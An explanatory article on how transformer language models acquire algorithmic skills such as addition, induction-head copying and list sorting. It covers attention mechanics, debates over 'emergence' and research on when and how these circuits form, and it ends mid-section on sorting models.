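# Algorithmic capabilities in transformer language models: how they arise and how they are tested

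## Transformers, algorithms and two meanings of "emergent"

An algorithmic capability of a language model is an ability to carry out a procedure, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, on inputs that never occurred in the model's training. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers write a program that trains the network on a large amount of text, slightly adjusting its weights after each prediction. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. The program contains no instructions for solving addition problems, but trained models can solve them. Many researchers have studied how the models do this and how far a correct sum is evidence of a general method.

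### From token to prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating between languages. The network had two halves, an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation piece by piece. Many later language models keep only the decoder.

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and numbers. In Meta's Llama3-8B model, every whole number up to 1,000 has its own token, so "47 + 25 =" is four tokens. The last token, "=", is the one to follow because the network predicts the next token at that position.

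The first step is embedding, in which a lookup table turns a token such as "=" into a vector, a list of numbers. This list has 512 numbers in the original transformer and tens of thousands in some large models. The network also needs information about the order of the tokens, which Vaswani and colleagues supplied by adding sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to the embeddings. Later models supply it in other ways.

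From here on, the vector at that position changes only by addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries, computes an update from them, and adds it to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

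A layer has two parts. The attention heads, several of them side by side, bring in information from other positions. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then works on each position separately. In the original transformer it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

The first matrix forms a couple of thousand weighted sums, and the maximum sets the negative ones to zero. Each resulting unit, or neuron, is therefore active on only some inputs. The second matrix determines what each active neuron adds to the stream.

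After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "=" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. If training has gone well, "72" gets the highest probability.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". After "=", it would give the same probabilities whatever numbers came before. To use the 47 and the 25, the network needs attention, which brings information from those tokens to the "=".

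### One attention head by hand

Vaswani and colleagues define attention by the formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold a query, a key and a value for each position. The head computes these short vectors from the residual stream with its own learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for how strongly the first reads from the second. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's result is the weighted average of the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys, stops the scores from growing with that length. This helps training because the softmax has almost no gradient when the scores are very large. The decoder also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that each position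 reads only from itself and earlier positions.

Take a toy model that receives two digits and an equals sign, "4 2 =", and should output their sum. Let each vector have just three entries: the digit's value, a mark for the first position, and a mark for the equals sign. (Real networks spread such facts over many entries.) Now suppose that one head forms its query as three times the third entry, its key as the second entry and its value as the first. Queries and keys have a single component here, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 1$. At "=" the query is 3, and the head computes:

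| Token | Vector | Key | Score (query × key) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.909 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 2 |
| = | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |

The weights are proportional to $e^3 \approx 20.1$ for the first digit and $e^0 = 1$ for each of the other two positions. The weighted sum of the values is 0.909 × 4 + 0.045 × 2 + 0.045 × 0, or about 3.73. The head adds this to the first entry of the stream at "=", which changes the stream there from (0, 0, 1) to (3.73, 0, 1). The position now holds an approximate copy of the first digit. With a query of 6 instead of 3, the copy would be 3.99.

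In that calculation, the queries and keys determined where the head read, and the values determined what it brought back. Replacing the 4 with a 9 raises the output to 8.28, and doubling the value matrix doubles the output, but neither changes the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues generalize this by splitting each head into two circuits. The QK circuit, built from the query and key matrices through the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, built from the value matrix and the output matrix that writes the result back, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head does with what it reads.

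Because a head stores its associations in two separate circuits, it can make a kind of error that Elhage and colleagues found in small models trained on text. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors are hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

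To finish the toy sum, a second head could copy the 2 into another entry of the stream at "=", and an MLP layer could combine the two digits into a vector that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score for "6". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found much the same arrangement in Llama3-8B. A few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and middle and later MLP layers raise the score of the answer.

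### Table, heuristics or algorithm

How the MLP layers get from 47 and 25 to 72 is a separate question. There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers (90 choices for each). A model that has seen 6,000 of them in training and gets all 6,000 right could be producing those answers in very different ways.

The model might have memorised a table, with 72 stored for the pair 47 and 25 and a separate entry for every other pair it has seen. Because nothing connects the entries, on the 2,100 sums it has not seen it can only guess or output the answer to a pair that looks similar. If the model works this way, its accuracy should drop sharply from seen to unseen sums.

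The model might instead rely on a collection of heuristics, partial rules that each favour some answers over others. For 47 + 25, one rule favours answers that end in 2 because the last digits are 7 and 5. Another favours answers from 60 to 78 because one number is in the forties and the other in the twenties. Together they leave 62 and 72. A third rule, for numbers in the upper halves of their decades, favours answers from 70 to 78, which leaves 72. None of these rules contains the answer, and all of them apply to sums the model has never seen. A model that works this way should get some unseen sums right and make errors that follow a pattern. Where the third rule is missing or weak, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten. Nikankin and colleagues report neurons that work like this. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers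 in that range.

The model might instead have an algorithm, a procedure that identifiable parts of the network carry out and that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs. In school addition, for example, we compute 47 + 25 by adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing 2 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 2 and 1 to get 7. The network's procedure need not be the same as this one. An algorithm works the same way whether or not 47 + 25 was in the training set, so accuracy should be the same on seen and unseen sums. A network with an algorithm for two-digit numbers could get all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers right but fail on 347 + 125 because it has no mechanism for a third column. That failure would not show that it lacked a two-digit algorithm.

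Good results on unseen sums rule out the pure table but do much less to separate the other two, because enough overlapping heuristics will cover all 8,100 cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, stresses that two models can give identical outputs but compute them in radically different ways. Changing the task gives some evidence of which method a model uses. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) interprets failures on altered versions of a familiar task as a sign that the earlier successes came from a narrow heuristic that does not transfer. The other way to find out is to examine the network's internal computations.

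### "Emergent" in two senses

Writers on language models often describe abilities like addition as "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reviewed this literature in *Large Language Models and Emergence* and found that writers use the word in two senses.

In one sense, an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Models trained to predict text, for example, also learned to add. In the other sense, used by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their examples include three-digit arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues quote figures for three-digit addition in models of that period: 1% correct with 6 billion parameters (weights), 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with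 175 billion.

Neither sense implies the other. Wei and colleagues list a case that fits the second but hardly fits the first. Researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on chosen examples) to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. The steps helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more. The benefit depended on size, even though researchers had trained the models directly in that skill. Conversely, a model could pick up an untaught skill through small, steady gains rather than a jump.

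Both senses have drawn objections. Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not explicitly trained for" is easily taken to mean "not learned from the training data", a much stronger claim for which they know of no evidence. Establishing it would require showing that nothing in the training text could have taught the skill, and no method exists for comparing training text and outputs closely enough to do that. Their objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that no designer programmed the procedure in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether the jumps in the curves are real or come from the way tests are scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears abruptly under right-or-wrong scoring but gradually under a finer measure.

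Krakauer and colleagues prefer to reserve "emergent" for a stricter meaning from the study of complex systems, which doesn't require a sudden change. A fluid has emergent properties in this sense because pressure and flow are enough to describe and predict its behaviour without tracking its molecules. By this standard, a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of emergence. A short description of how a network does addition would be much better evidence if it predicted the network's answers without referring to each of its weights.

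### Small trained models and prompted large ones

Researchers look for such descriptions in two settings. In one, they train a small transformer from random weights on a single artificial task, such as addition or sorting. In the other, they test an existing large language model by prompting it, without changing its weights. The prompt often contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem (few-shot prompting).

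Small models are easier to experiment on. The experimenter can list every possible input, choose which ones to hold back, and know that a test sum is new. With a large model that is usually impossible, since many developers do not disclose the training data and the web is full of worked sums. Retraining a small model with one thing changed also takes little compute, and the experimenter can inspect all its weights. Elhage and colleagues argue that modern models are so large and complicated that it helps to find simple patterns in small models first, then look for them in bigger ones. They studied models trained on text with at most two layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 96 layers. Even in models this small, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, writing out what one head's OV circuit does to every pair of tokens takes some 2.5 billion numbers.

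The mechanism found in a small network may not carry over to a large language model. A network trained only to add can devote all its weights to addition, and its training penalises every wrong sum. In a language model, sums are a small part of the training text, and rough rules that are usually right may be good enough. Large models also have many more layers across which a procedure can spread, including MLP layers, which the simplest studies leave out. The evidence also tends to be weaker for larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. It rated the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning (the improvement in prediction that comes from the text in the prompt) as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational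 for large models.

"Causal" here means that the researchers intervened in the network and observed the effect. In an ablation, they remove a component, or replace its activity with an uninformative value such as its average over many prompts, to see what the model can no longer do. In an interchange intervention, they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Nikankin and colleagues swapped activity between pairs of prompts such as "226 – 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and measured how far each swap moved probability from the first answer, 158, towards the second, 38.

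If the toy head above carries the first digit, then replacing its activity in a run on "4 2 =" with its activity from a run on "9 2 =" should change the answer from 6 to 11. If the answer stays at 6, either the explanation is wrong or some other part of the network also carries the digit.

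## Induction: continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text

Suppose a text contains a token A followed by a token B, and A later appears again. B is then a reasonable prediction for the next token. Two attention heads working together can make this prediction for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer models without MLP layers and called the one that makes the prediction an induction head. Researchers know more about how this two-head circuit works and forms than about almost any other circuit in language models, but they still disagree about how much of a large model's behaviour it explains.

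### The two-head circuit

Take the text "A B C A", with the model about to predict the fifth token. The circuit works in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position that holds B now also carries the information "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second A. It forms its keys from the marks that the previous-token head left. Query and key match only at B, so the head attends there.
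3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match with the query "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

Once the model has produced B, the text is "A B C A B", the example Barez and colleagues use. The representation at C already contains information about the B before it, so the same two heads now select C as the next token. They can reproduce a whole passage this way, one token at a time.

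The match can be partial. If the score is 6 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, the softmax gives B a weight of $e^6/(e^6+3)$, or 0.993. With a score of 3, B gets 0.87 and each of the other positions gets 0.043. The prediction then depends mostly on what followed A and slightly on which tokens occur anywhere in the text. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that two-layer induction circuits can blend evidence in this way. Older language models, which counted how often short sequences occurred, similarly blended longer and shorter contexts to handle sequences that were rare in their training data.

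This circuit needs two layers because a head's score depends only on the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, the vector at B contains B's embedding and perhaps its position, but nothing about the token before it, so the key at B is the same whether that token is A or X. A second head in the same layer can't help, because heads in one layer don't receive each other's output. One-layer models can do the task another way only if their vectors are exponentially larger, according to theoretical work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

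### A test with random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. In the second copy, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's first appearance (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). Ordinary text is a poor test because a model that predicts "Obama" after a second "Barack" might be copying from earlier in the text, or it might have learned the pair in training.

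A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the experimenter draws from them without regard to which are common in real text. A memorised table of word pairs therefore doesn't help predict the second copy, and the only useful information is in the first copy. Random tokens also rule out a less obvious alternative that Olsson and colleagues mention, a head that attends to any earlier token that would fit well as the next word, because no token fits better than another in random text.

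Researchers usually report the prefix-matching half as a score. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is the first copy, $r'_1, \dots, r'_n$ is the second, and $a(x \to y)$ is the attention that the head pays from $x$ to $y$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1}).$$

(For the last token, $r_{n+1}$ is the start of the second copy.) A perfect induction head scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest-scoring heads in eight small open models scored from 0.869 to 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

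These heads carry out an algorithm by the definition used for addition, since the rule works whatever A and B are. But the rule is only a heuristic for predicting English. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

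### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that uses the extra 450 tokens well has a lower loss at the 500th, and therefore a higher score.

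The score rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It then stayed at about 0.4 in both small and large models. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

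Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The key at B can now contain information about A without any help from an earlier layer. If induction causes the jump, one-layer models with this change should show it too. They did, and in deeper models the jump came earlier than before.

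The ablations are more direct evidence. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, because context can improve a model's predictions more when the model has become worse at ordinary prediction. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, where testing every head takes a lot of compute.

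The evidence for large models comes partly from examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads passed the random-token test and also matched more abstract patterns. When a sentence had appeared earlier in another language, one head attended from each word to the earlier counterpart of the next word. Another head worked on lines that followed one of four templates, each with a numbered label. At "January bird" it attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which was also a month followed by an animal, and ignored "grey bird", which shared a word. Over a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. These heads suggest that induction can extend from identical tokens to similar ones, although a handful of examples can't establish how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

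The full grading that Olsson and colleagues gave their evidence also covers a weaker claim and small models with MLP layers:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

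### Function-vector heads

The phrase "in-context learning" also has a more common meaning, the ability to learn a task from a few-shot prompt. A model can have in-context learning in one sense but not the other. For example, if the prompt contains "hot: cold", "big: small" and "fast:", the answer is "slow", which no head can copy because it does not appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two groups of researchers had described in 2023 and 2024. A function-vector head outputs a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite", rather than a particular answer. Researchers find these heads by an interchange intervention. They record a head's average output over many correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the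 prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, inserting the sum of the top-scoring heads' average outputs into the network restored most of the accuracy lost through shuffling.

They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 language tasks. Each prompt contained ten solved examples but not the answer being tested. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which seemed to support the older view.

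The two groups of heads are related, however. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the models none did, but the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing enough induction heads therefore also removes function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely.

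This could explain some earlier results that suggested the opposite. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing the top induction heads hurt performance on language and abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt argue that studies of this kind did not control for the overlap.

The choice of measure matters even more. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, they found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This would be expected if the loss measure mostly rewards repeating names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings and chosen the loss measure because it didn't depend on a selection of tasks. The ablations in larger models weaken their claim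 about using earlier text to predict later text but don't refute it. They are strong evidence against the claim when it is applied to learning a new task from examples.

Later experiments fit this division fairly well. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with models whose depth increased during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues found that removing heads with high induction scores impaired the recall of a list in order more than removing random heads did. Recalling a list in order is close to what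 the two-head circuit does.

Components other than attention heads matter even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* describes a copying experiment in which researchers removed either the top induction head or the MLP layer beside it. In the smallest model, removing the head lowered the in-context learning score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer lowered it by 2.16. The ablation doesn't show whether the MLP layer processes what the head copies or whether removing it simply disrupts the model more generally.

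Induction heads might still matter as a stage in the development of function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, an open family with saved copies from many points in training, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may lead to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs at once, but that fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

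*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested the stepping-stone idea directly by making induction less useful during training. Its training method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on every token that an induction circuit could predict. Models trained this way had fewer and weaker induction heads and no abrupt change, but they could still learn few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for this ability. Since some weaker ones remained, the experiment does not show that models could do without induction altogether.

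### Three parts that have to form together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small artificial task. Each input had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to output that character's label. Labels were assigned at random in each input, so memorising which label belonged to which character didn't help.

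For a long time the models' accuracy stayed at 50%. Random guessing among the five possible labels would give 20%, so the models had learned to pick one of the two labels in the input but not to tell which was correct. Accuracy then rose rapidly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The models also succeeded on characters they had never seen.

Researchers usually ablate components after training. Singh and colleagues instead fixed parts of the computation at their correct values *throughout* training, a method they call clamping, and observed how the remaining parts developed. If a part learns smoothly once the others are fixed, its own learning does not contain the jump. They identified three such parts:

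- the previous-token head, which marks each label with the character before it;
- the match, by which the induction head finds the mark that fits the current character;
- the copy, which carries the label from there to the output.

In these experiments, learning to copy was a separate source of delay from learning to match. Increasing the number of different characters slowed only the learning of the match, while increasing the number of labels slowed only the learning of the copy. Either change postponed the jump. Earlier explanations had focused on the previous-token head and the match, and many researchers had assumed that copying was easy.

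A simplified version of the toy model that Singh and colleagues use shows why three gradual processes can produce a sudden change. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the output is correct when their product is 1. The loss and the push that training gives to $a$ are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three strengths are 0.1, the push on $a$ is about 0.01, because improving one part hardly helps while the other two are weak. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.9, ninety times as large, and $a$ approaches its final value smoothly. When all three start small, they grow slowly at first, but each makes the others more useful as it grows, so the loss eventually falls fast.

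The trained models also had more induction heads than they needed. The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer reached about 98% accuracy with the others turned off, and the other seven together reached about the same accuracy without it. An experimenter who removed any one of those seven would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that it had no role. Models limited to one head in the second layer still learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads did help during training.

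### Predicting when the heads form

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the timing mathematically for a similar task. The model receives $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. If the item and label vectors have $D$ entries, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$.

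They proved that training moves these weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, whatever the size of $D$. The proof relies on symmetry. The items and labels are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them changes neither the data distribution nor the average training update. Only very regular weight matrices meet this condition, and 19 numbers can describe them. The result assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the entire data distribution. In experiments with ordinary training, the final weights had the predicted structure.

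Only three of the 19 numbers became large. Training the model with the other 16 held at zero gave almost the same learning curve. The three correspond to the parts that Singh and colleagues had isolated by clamping: $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the matching label, and $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues proved that the three parameters emerge in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the text, so the model retrieves an average of everything in it. The right label's share of that average is proportional to $1/N$, which is enough for training to strengthen $\gamma$. (This resembles the plateau in the character task, where models chose between the labels they had seen.) The model can then benefit from a better match, but the untrained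 first layer supplies only a faint trace of the right item. That adds another factor of $1/N$, so training initially strengthens $\beta$ at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ has grown, $\alpha$ follows quickly. The total time for the induction head to form grows as $N^2$, so for long inputs, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. This law requires stronger assumptions than the 19-dimensional result, including that only the three parameters can change and that the question always concerns the last pair.

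Training on natural text gives a different picture. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and also examined Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They varied the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each training text, and the batch size $B$, the number of texts in each update. They then fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

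$$N_{\text{tokens}} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For texts of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With a batch of 512, it gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 updates. With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, which may help explain why the models of Olsson and colleagues all changed in the same window despite their different sizes.

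In these experiments a longer context made the heads form after fewer updates, which seems to contradict the quadratic law. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study of artificial data, and their explanation applies here too. A longer natural text makes the right token harder to find, but it also supplies more tokens per update and contains more repeated pairs. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, every update already uses all the data and each input has exactly one useful match, so a longer context only makes the match harder to find. The fitted formula is therefore the better guide for ordinary pretraining. Applying it to today's largest models is still an extrapolation, because they have far more than 7 billion parameters.

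The training text must also contain enough repetition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token A recurred after an earlier "A B" (frequency) and how often B then followed it again (reliability). Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed at 10% frequency and 30% reliability, but not at 30% frequency and 10% reliability, although 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. If names recur but are followed by something different each time, copying what came after them earlier rarely helps predict the next token. With natural text, models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads.

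Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, asked whether the change is a discontinuity or only a fast, smooth rise. Their theory covers only the previous-token half of the circuit. In their setup, a single attention layer receives random tokens and must output, at each position, the token before it. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights, instead of following training step by step. They reduced the possible patterns to mixtures of attending equally to all positions and attending only to the previous one.

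With standard softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumped from the even spread to the previous-token pattern at about 300 training sequences in the main example. Networks trained in the usual way jumped at nearly the same point. In a simplified form of attention without the softmax, the previous-token pattern grew gradually. The amount of data needed for the softmax jump grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$, where $L$ is the sequence length. This result concerns the amount of data, so it can't be compared directly with the $N^2$ law for training time.

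Lavie and colleagues conclude that nothing observable in a softmax model would reveal the jump in advance. That is compatible with the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts the timing from other training runs rather than from early signs in the same run. But the theory assumes very wide networks, random tokens and training with the right answer supplied at every position, and it does not yet cover the full two-layer circuit. In that circuit, the previous-token head develops alongside the match and the copy, which could make the circuit appear more gradually or more abruptly.

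## Sorting: finding the next larger number

An induction head finds an earlier token by what came before it. Small transformers trained to sort numbers also copy a token from earlier in the text, but they select it by size. After each number, they copy the next larger one. Sorting is convenient to study because a short program can generate as many new lists as needed and check every answer. Researchers have found different procedures even among models that sort every test list correctly, and some of these procedures fail on longer lists.

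### Successor search

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained models on sequences such as [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8], which contain an unsorted list, a separator token and the same numbers in order. From the separator onwards, the model predicts one token at a time:

| Current token | Listed numbers above it | Attends mainly to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
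| SEP | (all of them) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The QK circuit makes each number attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than it, and the OV circuit copies that number to the output. The output becomes the current token, and the process repeats.

The model has to learn the order of the numbers from examples, because "5" and "8" are just two entries in its vocabulary. In a one-layer model, the QK circuit amounts to a table with a score for every pair of tokens. Suppose the score is very low for any number up to and including the current one, and falls by 1 with each step above it. If the current number is 3 and the larger numbers in the list are 5 and 8, they score −2 and −5, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the larger numbers were instead 4, 5, 6, 7 and so on, the 4 would get only about 0.63. Numbers that are close together are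 harder to separate, and many sorting models make mistakes on them.

Repeated successor search differs from textbook methods such as quicksort. Quicksort picks one number, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. It rearranges the list and uses earlier comparisons to avoid later ones. The model leaves the list in place and searches all of it for every output. Selection sort is closer to what the model does. It repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number, but it needs a record of what it has already taken. The model uses the current number as this record, because every smaller number should already be in the output.

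This shortcut drops repeated numbers. If a list contains two 5s, the search from the first 5 goes straight to 8 and skips the second 5. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues point out in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) that a single attention layer without positional information cannot sort such lists, because it would have to keep track of how many copies to output. The model also never goes back for a number it skips by mistake.

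Several other models trained to sort also use successor search. Bagiński and Kolly (2023), in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, found that a one-layer model searched the list for larger numbers and gave more weight to the nearer ones. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, compared the internal vectors of a two-layer model with MLP layers to the vectors for each vocabulary entry. With the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the vector at the separator best matched 5, the smallest number, after the first attention layer. When the current output was 43, the vector after the second attention layer matched both 43 and 78, the next larger number, and the last MLP layer then removed the match with 43.

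Such comparisons show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. Awasthi and Gupta found further support by training models to sort lists of up to 20 numbers. These models sorted fewer than 1% of lists of 100 correctly, even with far more data or up to 12 layers. When training alternated between sorting and naming the successor of a given number, accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52.4%. It reached 92.6% when a tenth of the training lists also contained extra repeats, which on their own had left accuracy near zero. Adding a counting task instead made the models generalise worse than training on sorting alone. These results are consistent with the idea that sorting in these models depends on finding successors, although a large language model that receives a list in a prompt may sort it in another way.

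The output format also affects what models learn. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers to sort lists of six or eight numbers by swapping two neighbours at a time, and rewarded them for finishing. In the accurate models, the attention scores roughly followed the order of the numbers. About 76% of swaps were between the neighbours whose scores differed most. Because the models could only make swaps, they could not have sorted by outputting each next larger number in turn.

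### How two heads share the work

Urdshals and Urdshals took their model from a public puzzle by Callum McDougall, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List* (2023). The model has one layer with two attention heads and no MLP. Each list contains ten different numbers from 0 to 50, so the vocabulary has 52 tokens including the separator. There are about 12.8 billion possible sets of ten numbers and only 150,000 training lists, so the model cannot be relying on a memorised table.

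To follow the model's complexity during training, they estimated its local learning coefficient, the exponent $\lambda$ in the rule that the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ when $\epsilon$ goes to zero. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, which they interpret as a simpler solution. Training went through these stages:

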